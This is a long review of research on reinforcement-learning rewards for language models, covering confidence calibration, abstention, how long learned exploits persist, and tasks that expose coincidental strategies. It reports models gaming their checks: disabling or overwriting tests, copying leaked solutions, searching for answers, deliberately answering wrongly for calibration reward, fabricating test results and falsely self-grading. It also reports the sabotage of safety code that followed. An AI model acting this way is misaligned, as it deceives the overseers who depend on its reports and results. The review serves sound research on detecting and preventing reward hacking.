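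The confidence reward in this method is the negative distance between the model's stated confidence and a target. If the target were only whether that one attempt succeeded, a model with a 60% chance of success would do best by stating 100%, because its average distance would be 0.4, compared with 0.48 for stating 60%. Ma and colleagues therefore blend the success rate of the whole group of attempts into the target, which gives the model a reason to state intermediate values.

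A calibration reward also depends on exploration. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models start reinforcement learning with their stated confidence concentrated in a narrow range, which limits the values they try. Stating a confidence is like any other action in a bandit problem, so a model that always states 95% never receives the higher reward for stating 60%. The paper proposes first fine-tuning the model on confidence values computed from its own success rates, which improved calibration across 16 benchmarks.

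### When a confidence reward pays for wrong answers

Rewarding calibration alone creates a perverse incentive, because a model that deliberately answers wrongly and states zero confidence is perfectly calibrated. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025), by Stangel, Bani-Harouni and colleagues, trained models with a logarithmic scoring rule and no separate reward for correctness. Damani and colleagues warn that larger models could exploit such a reward by giving wrong answers on purpose.

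Adding a reward for correctness removes the incentive only if that reward is large enough. Suppose it is 1 for a right answer and the Brier penalty has weight $k$. A model that honestly states its chance of success $p$ then earns, on average,

$$p - k\,p(1-p)$$

A model that gives up by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. With $k = 1$, the formula gives $p^2$, so trying is never worse than giving up. With $k = 2$, it gives $p(2p-1)$, which is negative when $p$ is between 0 and one half. A model with a 30% chance of being right would then earn −0.12 on average by trying, so it would do better by giving up.

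Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out in general which rewards avoid this problem. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. Higher confidence must never reduce the reward for a right answer or increase the reward for a wrong one. Honesty must pay best, which fixes how steeply $f$ rises relative to how steeply $g$ falls:

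$$\frac{f'(c)}{1-c} = \frac{-g'(c)}{c} \ge 0$$

Finally, at the lowest confidence, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. Both earn 0 when $k = 1$, but when $k = 2$ the right answer earns −1 and the wrong one 0, so the model can earn more by being wrong. A logarithmic score without a lower limit also fails, because its penalty for a right answer grows without bound as confidence approaches zero.

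The researchers tested these predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B with different rewards. The table gives its accuracy, in percent, on a version of HotpotQA with some of the source texts removed:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty, $k=1$ | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty, $k=2$ | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
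| Correctness and logarithmic penalty | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With $k = 2$, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as expected from a model that gives up when its chances are poor. Late in training, some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The logarithmic penalty did more damage, which also fits the theory, because this penalty makes giving up worthwhile whenever the chance of success is below about 65%.

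The conditions predicted less reliably whether a model would exploit a reward. On DeepMath, a set of math problems, the rewards with $k = 2$ and with the logarithmic penalty both reduced accuracy to nearly zero. On another math set, BigMath, the reward with $k = 2$ did no visible harm, even on problems the model solved only a third of the time. Meeting all the conditions didn't guarantee good results either. A model trained with one reward that met them ended with 33% accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems, compared with 53% when it was rewarded for correctness alone.

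Tan and colleagues also compared eight rewards that give a model no reason to answer wrongly, one of which scored only correctness. Models trained with that reward were generally the most overconfident. Each reward was used to train copies of the same models on the same questions, so the results are better evidence that the choice of reward affects stated confidence than a before-and-after comparison would be.

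### Rewarding a model for declining to answer

Another approach is to score the model's choice to answer or abstain, instead of a stated confidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proposed scoring a right answer as 1, an abstention as 0 and a wrong answer as $-t/(1-t)$. With $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds 75%.

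Tan and colleagues relate this to stated confidence. Stating 60% confidence amounts to agreeing to answer in every such test with a threshold below 60% and to abstain in the rest. Averaging the scores over many thresholds gives the kind of reward they consider safe. Damani's combined reward is one of these averages, with more weight on low thresholds.

A model rewarded for abstaining can learn to abstain every time. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and an intermediate amount $c$ for a safe fallback. In their maze test, a small neural network could either look for the goal or take a clear passage to a safe square. With $c = 0.4$, the network soon chose the safe square every time under both GRPO and RLOO, although every maze had a solution. Under RLOO, the network almost never used the fallback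 with $c = 0.1$, and its success rate soon stopped improving with $c = 0.2$.

The network learned to choose the fallback almost every time before it had become good at solving mazes. Because it chose the fallback with near certainty, the updates that could have reversed this were tiny. Several earlier methods, including one by Wei and colleagues (2026), also use ordinary policy gradients to train models to abstain, and Arora and colleagues argue that this approach is generally fragile.

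They replaced the expected reward with a weighted sum of logarithms,

$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1-p_E)$$

where $p_S$ is the probability of success and $p_E$ the probability of an error. Suppose a model succeeds 1% of the time and otherwise falls back, with $c = 0.4$. Doubling its success rate to 2% adds only 0.006 to the expected reward but 0.42 to the new objective. Rare successes therefore keep a strong influence on training.

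The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B-Base on math problems, with instructions that ranged from always attempting an answer to avoiding guesses. On AIME, the most cautious setting reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. If the least cautious setting always produced an answer, as its instructions demanded, the share of given answers that were right rose from about 21% to about 67%. (Some of the original 79.1% may be due to those instructions, which told the model to answer even when unsure.)

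The caution carried over to other subjects. On AbstentionBench, the model's score on a combined measure of how reliably it abstained when it should have was 0.472 in a less cautious setting and 0.677 in the most cautious one. A standard assistant version of the same model scored 0.590.

Rewards for expressing uncertainty can introduce biases. *UCPO* attributes reward hacking and overconfidence to such rewards, and calculates advantages separately for attempts that express uncertainty and attempts that give a definite answer.

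### Agents that predict their own failure

An agent on a long task needs to estimate whether the whole attempt will succeed, which it can't judge from the current step alone. Hathidara rewarded the household agent at each step with a Brier score, which compared its stated confidence with the eventual result. Four versions of this reward lowered the calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, without reducing the share of tasks completed.

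Much of this improvement came from the agent learning that failure was common. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, partly because failed attempts took more steps. The agent's average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that stated 5.7% confidence at every step would have had almost no calibration error, but its confidence would have been useless for telling successful attempts from failed ones.

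The agent also became somewhat better at distinguishing steps that led to success from those that led to failure. Among the 10% of early steps at which it was most confident, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. But this improvement came from recognizing which tasks were hard. Among attempts at the same task, the agent was no better than before at predicting which would succeed. In a second text game, it did improve at this during the first few steps.

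The household agent apparently learned only to recognize hard tasks, which is easier than noticing that its current approach is failing. This limits how far stated confidence can expose a coincidental strategy.

### Whether honest statements also loosen the strategy

The combined reward gives a model no reason to try alternatives to its usual strategy. If the model states its confidence honestly, a strategy that succeeds with probability $p$ earns $p^2$, so the strategy that succeeds most often still earns the most. A model could settle on a method that works 60% of the time, use it on every problem and state 60% each time. A sound method and an unsound one that succeed equally often earn the same reward.

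A model that always strikes out the shared digit and states 100% confidence is perfectly calibrated on the four fractions, because the trick never fails on them. It may also state 100% for 13/36, where the trick gives the wrong answer. Calibration on the training tasks therefore does not protect against a shortcut. Even the model trained with Damani's reward had a calibration error seven times as large on the unfamiliar benchmarks as on HotpotQA.

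Hathidara's experiments with recorded attempts suggest that a model's stated confidence and its policy can even move in opposite directions. Training made the agent's stated confidence a better predictor of success in all three environments, while the average entropy of its token choices fell about sixfold. In two of the environments, the policy became more certain of its tokens at steps from failed attempts than at steps from successful ones. The stated confidence alone would not have revealed this. However, the training also rewarded the agent for copying the recorded actions, which alone could explain the narrower policy.

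Ma and colleagues deliberately leave the reward for reasoning unchanged, so their method reinforces a coincidental strategy exactly as GRPO does. Stated confidence that better matches accuracy can still reduce the harm from such a strategy after training. Damani and colleagues took several answers to each question and weighted each one by its stated confidence, which was more accurate than a simple majority vote.

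Rewards for a safe fallback do change what a model does. Arora and colleagues trained a model to play Minesweeper, in which revealing a mine ends the game. When rewarded only for clearing the board, the model cleared 67.4% of boards and hit a mine on 17.0%, mostly late in the game, when a risky guess was often its only chance of reward. When it could earn half a point for finishing without hitting a mine, it cleared 77.4% and hit a mine on 6.0%. The researchers suspect that learning to play safely kept the model in positions from which it could still win.

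## How long learned exploits last after the reward is corrected

Withdrawing the reward for a strategy directly tests how firmly a model has learned it. If the model drops the strategy within a few training steps, the strategy was never firmly learned, however often the model had used it. Skinner ran this test on a pigeon that had learned to hop, and it kept hopping long after the food stopped and started again when the food returned.

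Researchers can measure how long a strategy lasts after it stops being rewarded and how quickly it returns when it is rewarded again. A model might drop a strategy immediately but later relearn it much faster than it first learned it, in which case the correction suppressed the strategy without erasing it.

Exploits suit this test well. Researchers can repair the flaw in the checker, so they know exactly when the strategy stops paying.

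### Eighty steps of correct reward

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen programming model with GRPO on about 3,200 competition problems. They scored every program with two sets of tests. The reward depended only on an incomplete set, which left three ways to pass without solving the problem. The researchers used a second, complete set to check whether the programs actually solved the problems. They counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the incomplete tests and less than 10% on the complete ones.

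At first, training worked as intended. The pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% around step 100, but then fell to 12% while the pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 86%. Hacks made up a quarter of all programs by about step 164 and eventually about 65%.

Around step 180, when 40% of programs were hacks, the researchers made several copies of the model and continued training each with a different reward, without telling the model about the change. In three copies, they blocked two of the three exploits. Within 60 steps, the exploit that still worked accounted for 49% to 61% of all programs, depending on which one it was, so the model had learned something more general than a single trick.

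Another copy of the model earned reward only for passing the complete tests. Its hacks fell from 40% to 6% of programs within 20 steps and then to 3%, and it regained most of its honest performance. By this measure, the exploit was easy to remove, but the model also relearned it quickly. When the researchers switched it back to the flawed tests after 80 steps of correct reward, hacks reached a quarter of all programs again in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

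The faster return doesn't require any hidden memory of the exploit. In the softmax equation for two strategies, a strategy that starts at 3% reaches 25% about seven times sooner than one that starts at 0.4%. If hacks made up about 0.4% of programs when training began, the 3% that remained after the correction could explain the whole difference. This is only a rough guide, because a real model has more than two strategies.

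Beigi and colleagues also did not train a control copy on the complete tests from the beginning and then expose it to the flawed ones. When the flawed tests returned, the model had already trained for about 260 steps on these problems, and becoming a better programmer might have helped it find exploits faster even if it had never used one. Without that control, the experiment cannot show how much of the speed came from the earlier hacking.

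### Knowing an exploit and using it

Beigi and colleagues also tested whether the model could recognize exploits. At each stage of training, they showed it the same set of hacks and asked whether each program solved the problem, whether a limited checker would accept it, and how it might pass despite failing the task. Two other models graded the answers. The recognition score is the share of hacks for which the model gave a clear answer to all three questions.

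| Reward after step 180 | Programs that were hacks at the end | Recognition score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed tests | about 65% | 0.78 |
| Complete tests | 3% | 0.71 |
| A random number | 4–7% | about 0.15 |

The score was 0.74 when the copies split. Correct reward therefore almost stopped the hacking but left the model able to explain the exploits. Blocking all three exploits had a similar effect on the score, which ended at 0.73.

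Only the random reward brought the score back to the level of an honest model. This is surprising, since random rewards strengthened some models' existing habits in earlier experiments. Beigi and colleagues conclude that the knowledge fades when the reward carries no consistent signal. But random rewards may have made the model worse at answering questions in general, which would also lower the score. The researchers did not return this copy to the flawed tests, so its low score doesn't show that it would have relearned the exploit more slowly.

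A model can know how an exploit works without being inclined to use it. An instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters had a higher recognition score than the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model (0.82 against 0.78), but fewer of its programs were hacks (48% against 65%). Still, the score helped predict hacking under a flawed reward. Among versions of the model that hacked less than 5% of the time, those with low scores hacked 5% of the time after another 20 steps, while those with high scores hacked 37% of the time. The model trained on the complete tests hacked 3% of the time and had a high score, so its quick relapse fits this pattern.

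The knowledge also seems to contribute to the behavior. When Beigi and colleagues removed the patterns of internal activity associated with the knowledge, the share of hacks fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary programming tasks fell only from 61% to 59%. The removal also caused more ordinary failures, so they don't recommend it as a remedy.

With the same training, hacks made up 8% of programs from a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48% from one with 7 billion. This effect of model size may help explain why wrong programs did not spread in the earlier experiment with leaky Python tests, which used models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

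### A stronger habit and a weaker false belief

A model could hack because it mistakes the hack for a solution. Early in training, this one often did. Beigi and colleagues classified what the model's reasoning implied about a fixed set of hacks (the remaining cases were uncertain):

| Training step | Treated the hack as correct | Acknowledged that it was incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 82% | 11% |
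| 80 | 53% | 34% |
| 200 | 14% | 74% |

In one example, the task was to sort a list. At step 40, the model submitted a trick that passed the tests and reasoned as though it had met the requirement. At step 80, it expressed uncertainty about whether the trick counted. At step 140, it wrote that the trick didn't sort anything, predicted that the tests would accept it anyway, and submitted it.

So the habit grew stronger while the false belief behind it weakened. This is some of the clearest evidence against the idea that rewarding a bad strategy must also make a model more confident that the strategy is sound. The reward depended on the program, whatever the model thought of it. However, the experiment does not show that the flawed reward improved the model's judgment, because a copy trained on the complete tests might have become just as good at spotting hacks.

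Other models were less aware of what they were doing, or at least less open about it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a required check. In 72% of the episodes where a model took a shortcut, it explicitly justified doing so in its reasoning, often as a legitimate way to solve the problem. One model made up its test results and described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints".

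How long an exploit lasts may depend on how obvious it is. Making every comparison succeed is clearly not a way to sort a list, whereas skipping a check under time pressure is easier to excuse.

A reward can also affect what a model asserts. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes an experiment in which models answered questions and then graded themselves. When audits were rare, the models learned to report that their answers were correct whether or not they were. Outcome reward produced unjustified confident statements here because the statements themselves earned the reward, though the models may not have believed them.

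### A few bad examples in the starting data

In Beigi's experiment, the exploit emerged during reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) investigated whether an exploit can come from earlier training. Their models had to combine a few given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Each model received the problem and the test as two files and could pass by altering either one. The researchers could identify every hack by checking each expression against the original problem.

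The researchers first trained eight models with a reward for passing the test. Only two learned to hack, and the other six got better at the arithmetic. They then took models that had not hacked and, before reinforcement learning, had them imitate about 15,600 solutions by o4-mini, an OpenAI model. As is common practice, they had kept only solutions that passed the test. About 1.2% of these were hacks that o4-mini had produced unprompted.

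After the imitation stage, all the models still almost never hacked. But within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, several were hacking, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually did so on 96% of problems. Smaller models were more resistant, and one 8-billion-parameter Llama model never took up the exploit. In a separate test with small models and a fixed amount of imitation data, models started hacking later when 5% of that data was hacks than when 10% or 20% was.

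This resembles Geodesic's toy model, in which a rare exploit that earns more reward than honest work eventually becomes the dominant strategy. The examples also determined which exploit the model used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nearly always disabled the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done. A smaller Qwen model that had discovered hacking by itself instead changed the problem so that its own expression was the right answer.

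Khalifa and colleagues tried four remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All of them kept hacking below 20%, but they had very different effects on honest work:

| Remedy | Effect on correct solutions |
|---|---|
| Removing the hacks from the imitation data | Rose to about 78%, the best result |
| Paying less for detected hacks | Recovered and kept improving |
| Telling the model not to alter the test | Fell to zero with a strict instruction, and to about 40% with a mild one |
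| Inoculation prompting | Fell early, then partly recovered |

In inoculation prompting, developers instruct the model to use the loophole during training and leave that instruction out afterward. This is meant to teach the model to hack only when told to.

The penalties worked even though a hack still earned more than a failure. With the smallest penalty, a hack earned 0.75 and a correct solution earned 1, so hacking had the higher expected reward on any problem that the model solved honestly less than 75% of the time. With the largest penalty, a hack earned 0.25, and that threshold fell to 25%. Consistent with this, larger penalties suppressed hacking more. Applying the penalties didn't require checking the arithmetic, because every hack in this game alters a file, which a simple file comparison can detect.

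All four remedies were in place before reinforcement learning had amplified the exploit, so the results show how to stop an exploit from growing but not how long an established one lasts. The researchers did not remove the penalty afterward to see whether hacking would return.

### Exploits that carry over to other tasks

Correcting the reward on one task may leave the habit in place on others. Khalifa and colleagues gave their models problems from HumanEval, a standard programming test, and let them see a few of the test cases. Among solutions that passed the visible cases, the share that a monitoring model classified as hacks was 3% for the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 38% after training on the arithmetic game. These hacks wrote the expected answers into the program, which is not how the model had cheated in the game. Penalizing hacks in the game lowered the share on HumanEval to 15%,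 still five times the original rate. (Some of that may come from the imitation stage. The monitor's agreement with human reviewers was also only moderate to substantial.)

In IBM Research's experiments, models that had learned one exploit often applied it to new tasks or found further exploits more quickly, and models that imitated them also cheated more. An exploit can therefore persist in models that learned from the original model's outputs, even after the original model is corrected.

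The effects may extend beyond cheating. According to Khalifa and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that Claude models that had learned to hack programming tasks later sabotaged safety-related code and cooperated with malicious users in unrelated tests. Thaman notes that some countermeasures reduced these effects. Beigi and colleagues found that versions of their model with higher recognition scores gave more harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. Both measures rose during training, so the correlation alone doesn't show that one caused the other, although the recognition score rose about 45 steps earlier.

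### Patches that leave the loophole open

An exploit may also survive because the correction missed the flaw. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained models in 72 simulated systems of rules, such as airline ticketing or drug patents. The model read the rules and wrote a plan, and another model simulated and scored the results. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the researchers added a rule in plain language to close it. Any later plan that broke this rule received no reward.

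The experiment ran for 100 rounds instead of the usual 10 in five of these systems. Scores mostly peaked early, but the model kept finding loopholes until the end. Many of the later plans reused the same mechanism, reworded to comply with the new rules. This happened in the patent system and in one about credit cards. The patches had often banned a particular description of the exploit but left the underlying incentive intact.

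When Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties in the scoring rules by up to 20, the models took longer to find their first loophole but eventually found nearly as many. In three of the systems, the researchers also tried methods that limit how far training can change a model. Without these methods, models rediscovered 70% of the loopholes that real regulators had closed. The most effective method, making the model's outputs less random, lowered this to 57%.

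One of the methods, periodically resetting the trained weights, made little difference. If the loopholes had survived mainly because the behavior was ingrained in the weights, resetting them should have helped more. More likely, the model kept finding the loopholes again because they still earned reward. This experiment is therefore evidence about incomplete corrections, and much weaker evidence that models keep using a strategy after it stops earning reward.

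The model also flagged only 37% of its own loopholes on average when Liu and colleagues asked it to criticize its plans. It was better at flagging exploits that raised explicit legal or ethical issues than those that relied on procedural ambiguities. This supports the suggestion that a false belief is easier to correct when the exploit is blatant.

### Thoughts that merely accompany success

Training reinforces every token in a rewarded attempt, including thoughts that didn't contribute to its success. The essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL* argues that much of what models write in their reasoning is left over from this process. These passages appeared in successful attempts during training, but the model doesn't need them to reach its answer.

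The essay's main example is a model that approves or rejects loan applications. A hidden rule determines the reward, such as approving every Canadian applicant. At first the model approves some Canadians by chance, giving reasons unrelated to their nationality, such as a good job or a university degree. Training reinforces these reasons together with the approval. Meanwhile, the model may learn to respond to nationality without ever mentioning it.

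Experiments by Andy Arditi and colleagues, which the essay discusses, support part of this account. In one version, the hidden rule was to approve applicants whose net income was above zero, and in another, those whose net income was below zero. A model that mentions income will usually favor applicants with higher incomes, so mentioning it leads to the right decision under the first rule and the wrong one under the second. Across the rules tested, training tended to make the model mention the relevant fact more often if mentioning it initially correlated with correct answers, and less often if it correlated with wrong ones. The model can therefore learn to base its decision on income while writing about something else.

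Arditi also tested whether the trained model still needed its reasoning. With reasoning, its decisions matched the hidden rule 99.5% of the time. When he forced it to decide immediately, they matched 73.6% of the time with the original instructions and 81.3% with instructions that didn't ask for reasoning. Arditi concludes that the reasoning was mostly unnecessary and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format.

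Some of the written reasoning probably did help, or at least gave the model room to compute the answer. If approvals and rejections were about equally common, guessing would have matched the rule half the time. When it couldn't reason, the model would then have kept only about half to two thirds of its advantage over guessing.

An exploit loses its reward as soon as someone repairs the checker. Without a penalty for long answers, though, the repair does nothing to remove a harmless false statement. Suppose a model always writes that applicants with degrees repay their loans, then decides by another rule that works. Attempts with and without the statement earn the same reward, so training does not push the model to drop it. A commenter on the essay objected that a length penalty would remove most of the useless text, and the author agreed that it probably would.

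False statements of this kind may therefore last longer than the exploits they accompanied. The loan experiment doesn't test this directly, because nobody changed the hidden rule after training. It also can't show whether the model believes what it writes, because a passage that has no effect on the model's decision is weak evidence of belief.

### What developers report

Developers have found exploits in their own large training runs. In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 27-billion-parameter Qwen models on several kinds of work at once, including adding features to existing software. Some of the training environments accidentally contained the finished code. In one early run, the model used leaked code in 12.33% of its attempts at feature development and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned any reward.

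These figures show how strongly training can favor a leak. If every attempt that used leaked code earned reward, then about 29% of all attempts earned reward, compared with only about 19% of those that didn't use a leak. On that assumption, almost half of the rewarded attempts were copies. Zhang and colleagues removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files. These changes take away the reward for copying, but a model may keep looking for leaked answers after they are gone.

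Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a more elaborate defense for two much larger models. In early experiments, Xiaomi's model sometimes retrieved the published fix for a software bug instead of working it out. The company therefore trained it on corrected versions of these attempts, in which it recognizes the mistake and continues legitimately. Xiaomi also cut off network access, deleted leftover copies of solutions, and had another AI agent search the environments for remaining exploits until it found none. During training, a grading model examined groups of attempts and gave confirmed hacks zero reward.

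Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the final run for both models, so known exploits don't have to spread in a large training run. But the figure counts only the hacks Xiaomi detected, and the company used so many safeguards at once that it's unclear which ones mattered.

Xiaomi compared runs of its smaller model with and without the grader. Without the grader, the model's answers quickly grew longer, and audits found more and more workarounds that made the tests more likely to pass, such as code that ignores errors. With the grader, the model made smaller and more precise changes. This is better evidence than a single run, but the grader also rewarded higher-quality solutions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of penalizing hacks.

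Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested whether finished models still look for leaked answers when there are none. Gui gave nine recent models 20 difficult problems from three large software projects, with three attempts at each. All later versions of the code had been removed and the network was blocked, but nearly every model still searched for a leaked answer. The models usually began with honest work and searched when they got stuck, first in the project's history and then elsewhere on the computer. On 18 of the 20 problems, at least one model searched.

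The smaller of Xiaomi's two models was among those that searched. This is consistent with Xiaomi's figure, because Gui counted attempts to find an answer, whereas Xiaomi counted confirmed use of one. The two results suggest that a model can have a low rate of successful hacks in training and still tend to look for them. Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception, as Gui's method flagged it on only one problem, where inspecting the installed software was a reasonable part of the job.

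Gui calls the searching a shortcut that models learned in training environments with leaked answers. That is plausible, and Zhang and colleagues have shown that such environments exist. But Gui didn't compare any model with an earlier version of itself. A model might also search because people do so in the text it learned from, or because it is stuck and reasons that a quick search takes little effort. In one run, a model failed to find the published fix and then worked out its own from the code, so it didn't stick with searching after that had failed.

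Thaman's benchmark includes a closer comparison, between two DeepSeek models built on the same pretrained model. After pretraining, DeepSeek-V3 was trained mainly on example answers, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. V3 used an exploit in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%, and the gap appeared in all four families of tasks. Because their training also differed in other ways, Thaman treats the result as an association.

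To establish that rewarded leaks cause a lasting habit of searching, a developer would have to train two copies of one model on the same tasks, leaving the leaks in for one copy and removing them for the other. The developer would then give both copies the same further training without leaks, followed by a test like Gui's. If the first copy still searched more often than the second, the difference would measure how much of the habit remained after the correction.

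## Training tasks and methods that expose coincidental strategies

Developers can fix a flaw in the checker only after someone finds it. For a coincidence that nobody has noticed, they can reward sound reasoning steps, if they have a reliable judge, or change the training tasks so that the coincidence no longer earns reward. They can also train a model to keep several explanations of its past rewards, so that it has an alternative when its main explanation fails.

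### Checking the same strategy several times

Suppose a wrong strategy answers true-or-false questions correctly half the time by luck, while a sound strategy answers them correctly 90% of the time. If each attempt is rewarded for answering one question correctly, the sound strategy earns reward 1.8 times as often as the wrong one. If an attempt must answer four independent questions correctly to earn reward, the sound strategy succeeds 66% of the time and the wrong one about 6% of the time, so the sound strategy earns reward more than 10 times as often.

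Extra checks don't expose a program that exploits the checker by making every comparison succeed, because it passes any number of them. They also fail to expose a trick if they all share the feature that makes it work. For example, simplifying a fraction by striking out the shared digit gives the right answer for 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. A fifth check on 13/36 exposes the trick, which then earns nothing if the reward requires all five correct answers, but still earns 0.8 if the reward is the average over the five fractions.

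In *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples*, Goldman, Latcinnik and colleagues (2017) trained a small neural network to read a sentence about a picture of colored shapes, such as "There is a small yellow item not touching any wall", and translate it into a program that tests whether the sentence is true. Luck is a severe problem in this task because there are only two possible outputs, so a random program is often right. The dataset pairs each sentence with four pictures, and the researchers rewarded a program only if its output was right for all four.

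This reward wasn't enough by itself. Out of 1,600 programs that guess at random, about 100 would still pass, and a network that starts from random parameters rarely finds the correct program. The researchers therefore wrote programs by hand for 106 sentence patterns and filled in different colors, shapes and numbers to generate about 6,000 examples for the network to imitate first. In later training, they also recorded which kinds of program had earned reward for which kinds of sentence, so that success on one sentence guided the search on similar ones. The table gives results in percent:

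| Training | Accuracy | Sentences right on all four pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Four-picture reward with hand-written patterns | 85.7 | 67.4 |
| One-picture reward with hand-written patterns | 58.2 | 11.2 |
| Four-picture reward alone | 53.2 | 7.1 |

Always answering "true" would have scored 55.3%. The successes in the second row look like luck. A network that was right on each picture independently 58.2% of the time would be right on all four 11.5% of the time, almost exactly the observed figure. The same calculation for the first row gives 54%, well below the observed 67.4%, which is to be expected if most programs were either right in general or wrong.

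The method takes little computation, but it needs several labeled cases for each question and an output that can run on all of them, such as a program rather than a single numerical answer. Language models that write code already train this way when the reward requires passing every test. The wrong programs that passed about three weak tests in Zhang's experiment show how much the protection depends on the variety of the tests.

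### Comparing answers with other questions and with their own

A wrong program that happens to fit one sentence often interprets a phrase in a way that fits no other sentence. In *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing*, Gupta, Singh and Gardner (2021) used the same pictures but paired sentences that share a phrase, such as "There are two boxes with three yellow squares" and "There are three yellow squares". They estimated which parts of each program came from the shared phrase using the network's attention weights, which indicate the words it relied on at each step. They then added a bonus to the ordinary reward, and the bonus was larger when those parts matched more closely.

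The bonus raised the share of sentences that were right on all four pictures from 73.6% to 75.9% on one set of test sentences and from 69.6% to 71.0% on another. Redesigning the programming language had already raised both shares by more than 8 points. In the old language, "items of at least two different colors" required one function for a whole picture and another for a single box, so the same phrase corresponded to different functions even in correct programs.

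Gupta and colleagues had to identify the shared phrases by hand. The bonus also can't detect a mistake that a model makes everywhere, such as striking out the shared digit in every fraction, because the model is still consistent.

Another method compares a solution with the question it is meant to answer. *A Mutual Information Maximization Approach for the Spurious Solution Problem* (Shao, Shang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question that depends on the year the Battle of Powder River began. The passage mentions 1876 twice, first as the year of the battle and then as the year of an event during it. A model that takes the number from the second mention gets the right answer for the wrong reason.

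Their method starts from a list of candidate solutions that all give the right answer. A second model learns to reconstruct the question from a solution, and the main model then trains on the candidate that makes the original question most probable. This increases the mutual information between questions and solutions, a measure of how much each reveals about the other.

The researchers compared this with training a model on whichever candidate it already considered most probable, which creates a feedback loop that reinforces the strategy the model initially favors. They read the models' solutions to 50 test questions that the models had answered correctly but by different routes. The solutions were correct 58% of the time with the new method, 10% with training on the most probable candidate, and 30% with a variant that skipped those candidates when the model's confidence was low.

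The gap was also large when there were many candidates. On 10,000 training questions about database tables, with an average of about 1,550 candidate queries each, the models trained on the candidates they rated most likely produced the reference query less than 14% of the time, compared with about 46% for the new method. Accuracy on final answers improved much less, by 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points over the best alternative on the four full datasets, so testing only the answers would not have shown most of the difference.

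Using the second model's score as a reward worked badly. When the researchers tried an earlier reinforcement learning method that does this, a reading comprehension score fell from 72 to 36 within 1,000 steps. Their own method uses the second model only to choose among solutions that already give the right answer.

The experiments used pretrained language models far smaller than those in use today. Listing the candidate solutions in advance is practical for equations and database queries but much harder for free-form reasoning. The method also assumes that a bad solution fits its question poorly. That assumption fails for a solution that reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the sixes, because anyone could reconstruct the problem from it.

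### The coin at the end of the level

These methods check individual solutions for coincidences, but a whole set of training tasks can share the same coincidence. In CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels, a character starts on the left and earns reward only by reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) always placed the coin at the right-hand end during training. When they moved it for testing, the agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

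The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal. The training levels varied in many ways, but the coin was always at the end of the level.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the agents much more likely to go for it, and raising that share helped further. Even at 2%, the two strategies no longer earn the same reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents also learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level.

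A little variety in training tasks isn't always enough to expose a coincidental strategy. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at random within a region around the top right corner. The agents kept relying on the corner location until the region was quite large.

### Choosing the levels where the agent does worst

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) analyze when varied levels are too rare to expose a coincidental strategy. Suppose a mouse gets 1 point for reaching the cheese, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 points per level on average. If training stops once the average score is within 0.01 of the best possible, it may produce a mouse that ignores the cheese.

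The proposed remedy is to minimize the worst regret instead of maximizing the average score. Regret is the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's own score. During training, a second program called the adversary searches for levels with high regret, and the agent practices on those. The mouse's average regret is 0.01, but it can reach 1 on a level with the cheese elsewhere. The adversary therefore keeps choosing such levels until the mouse goes to the cheese wherever it is.

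The researchers prove that if an agent comes within a small margin of the lowest achievable worst-case regret, its average score is within the same margin of the best possible for any mixture of the available levels, including mixtures never used in training.

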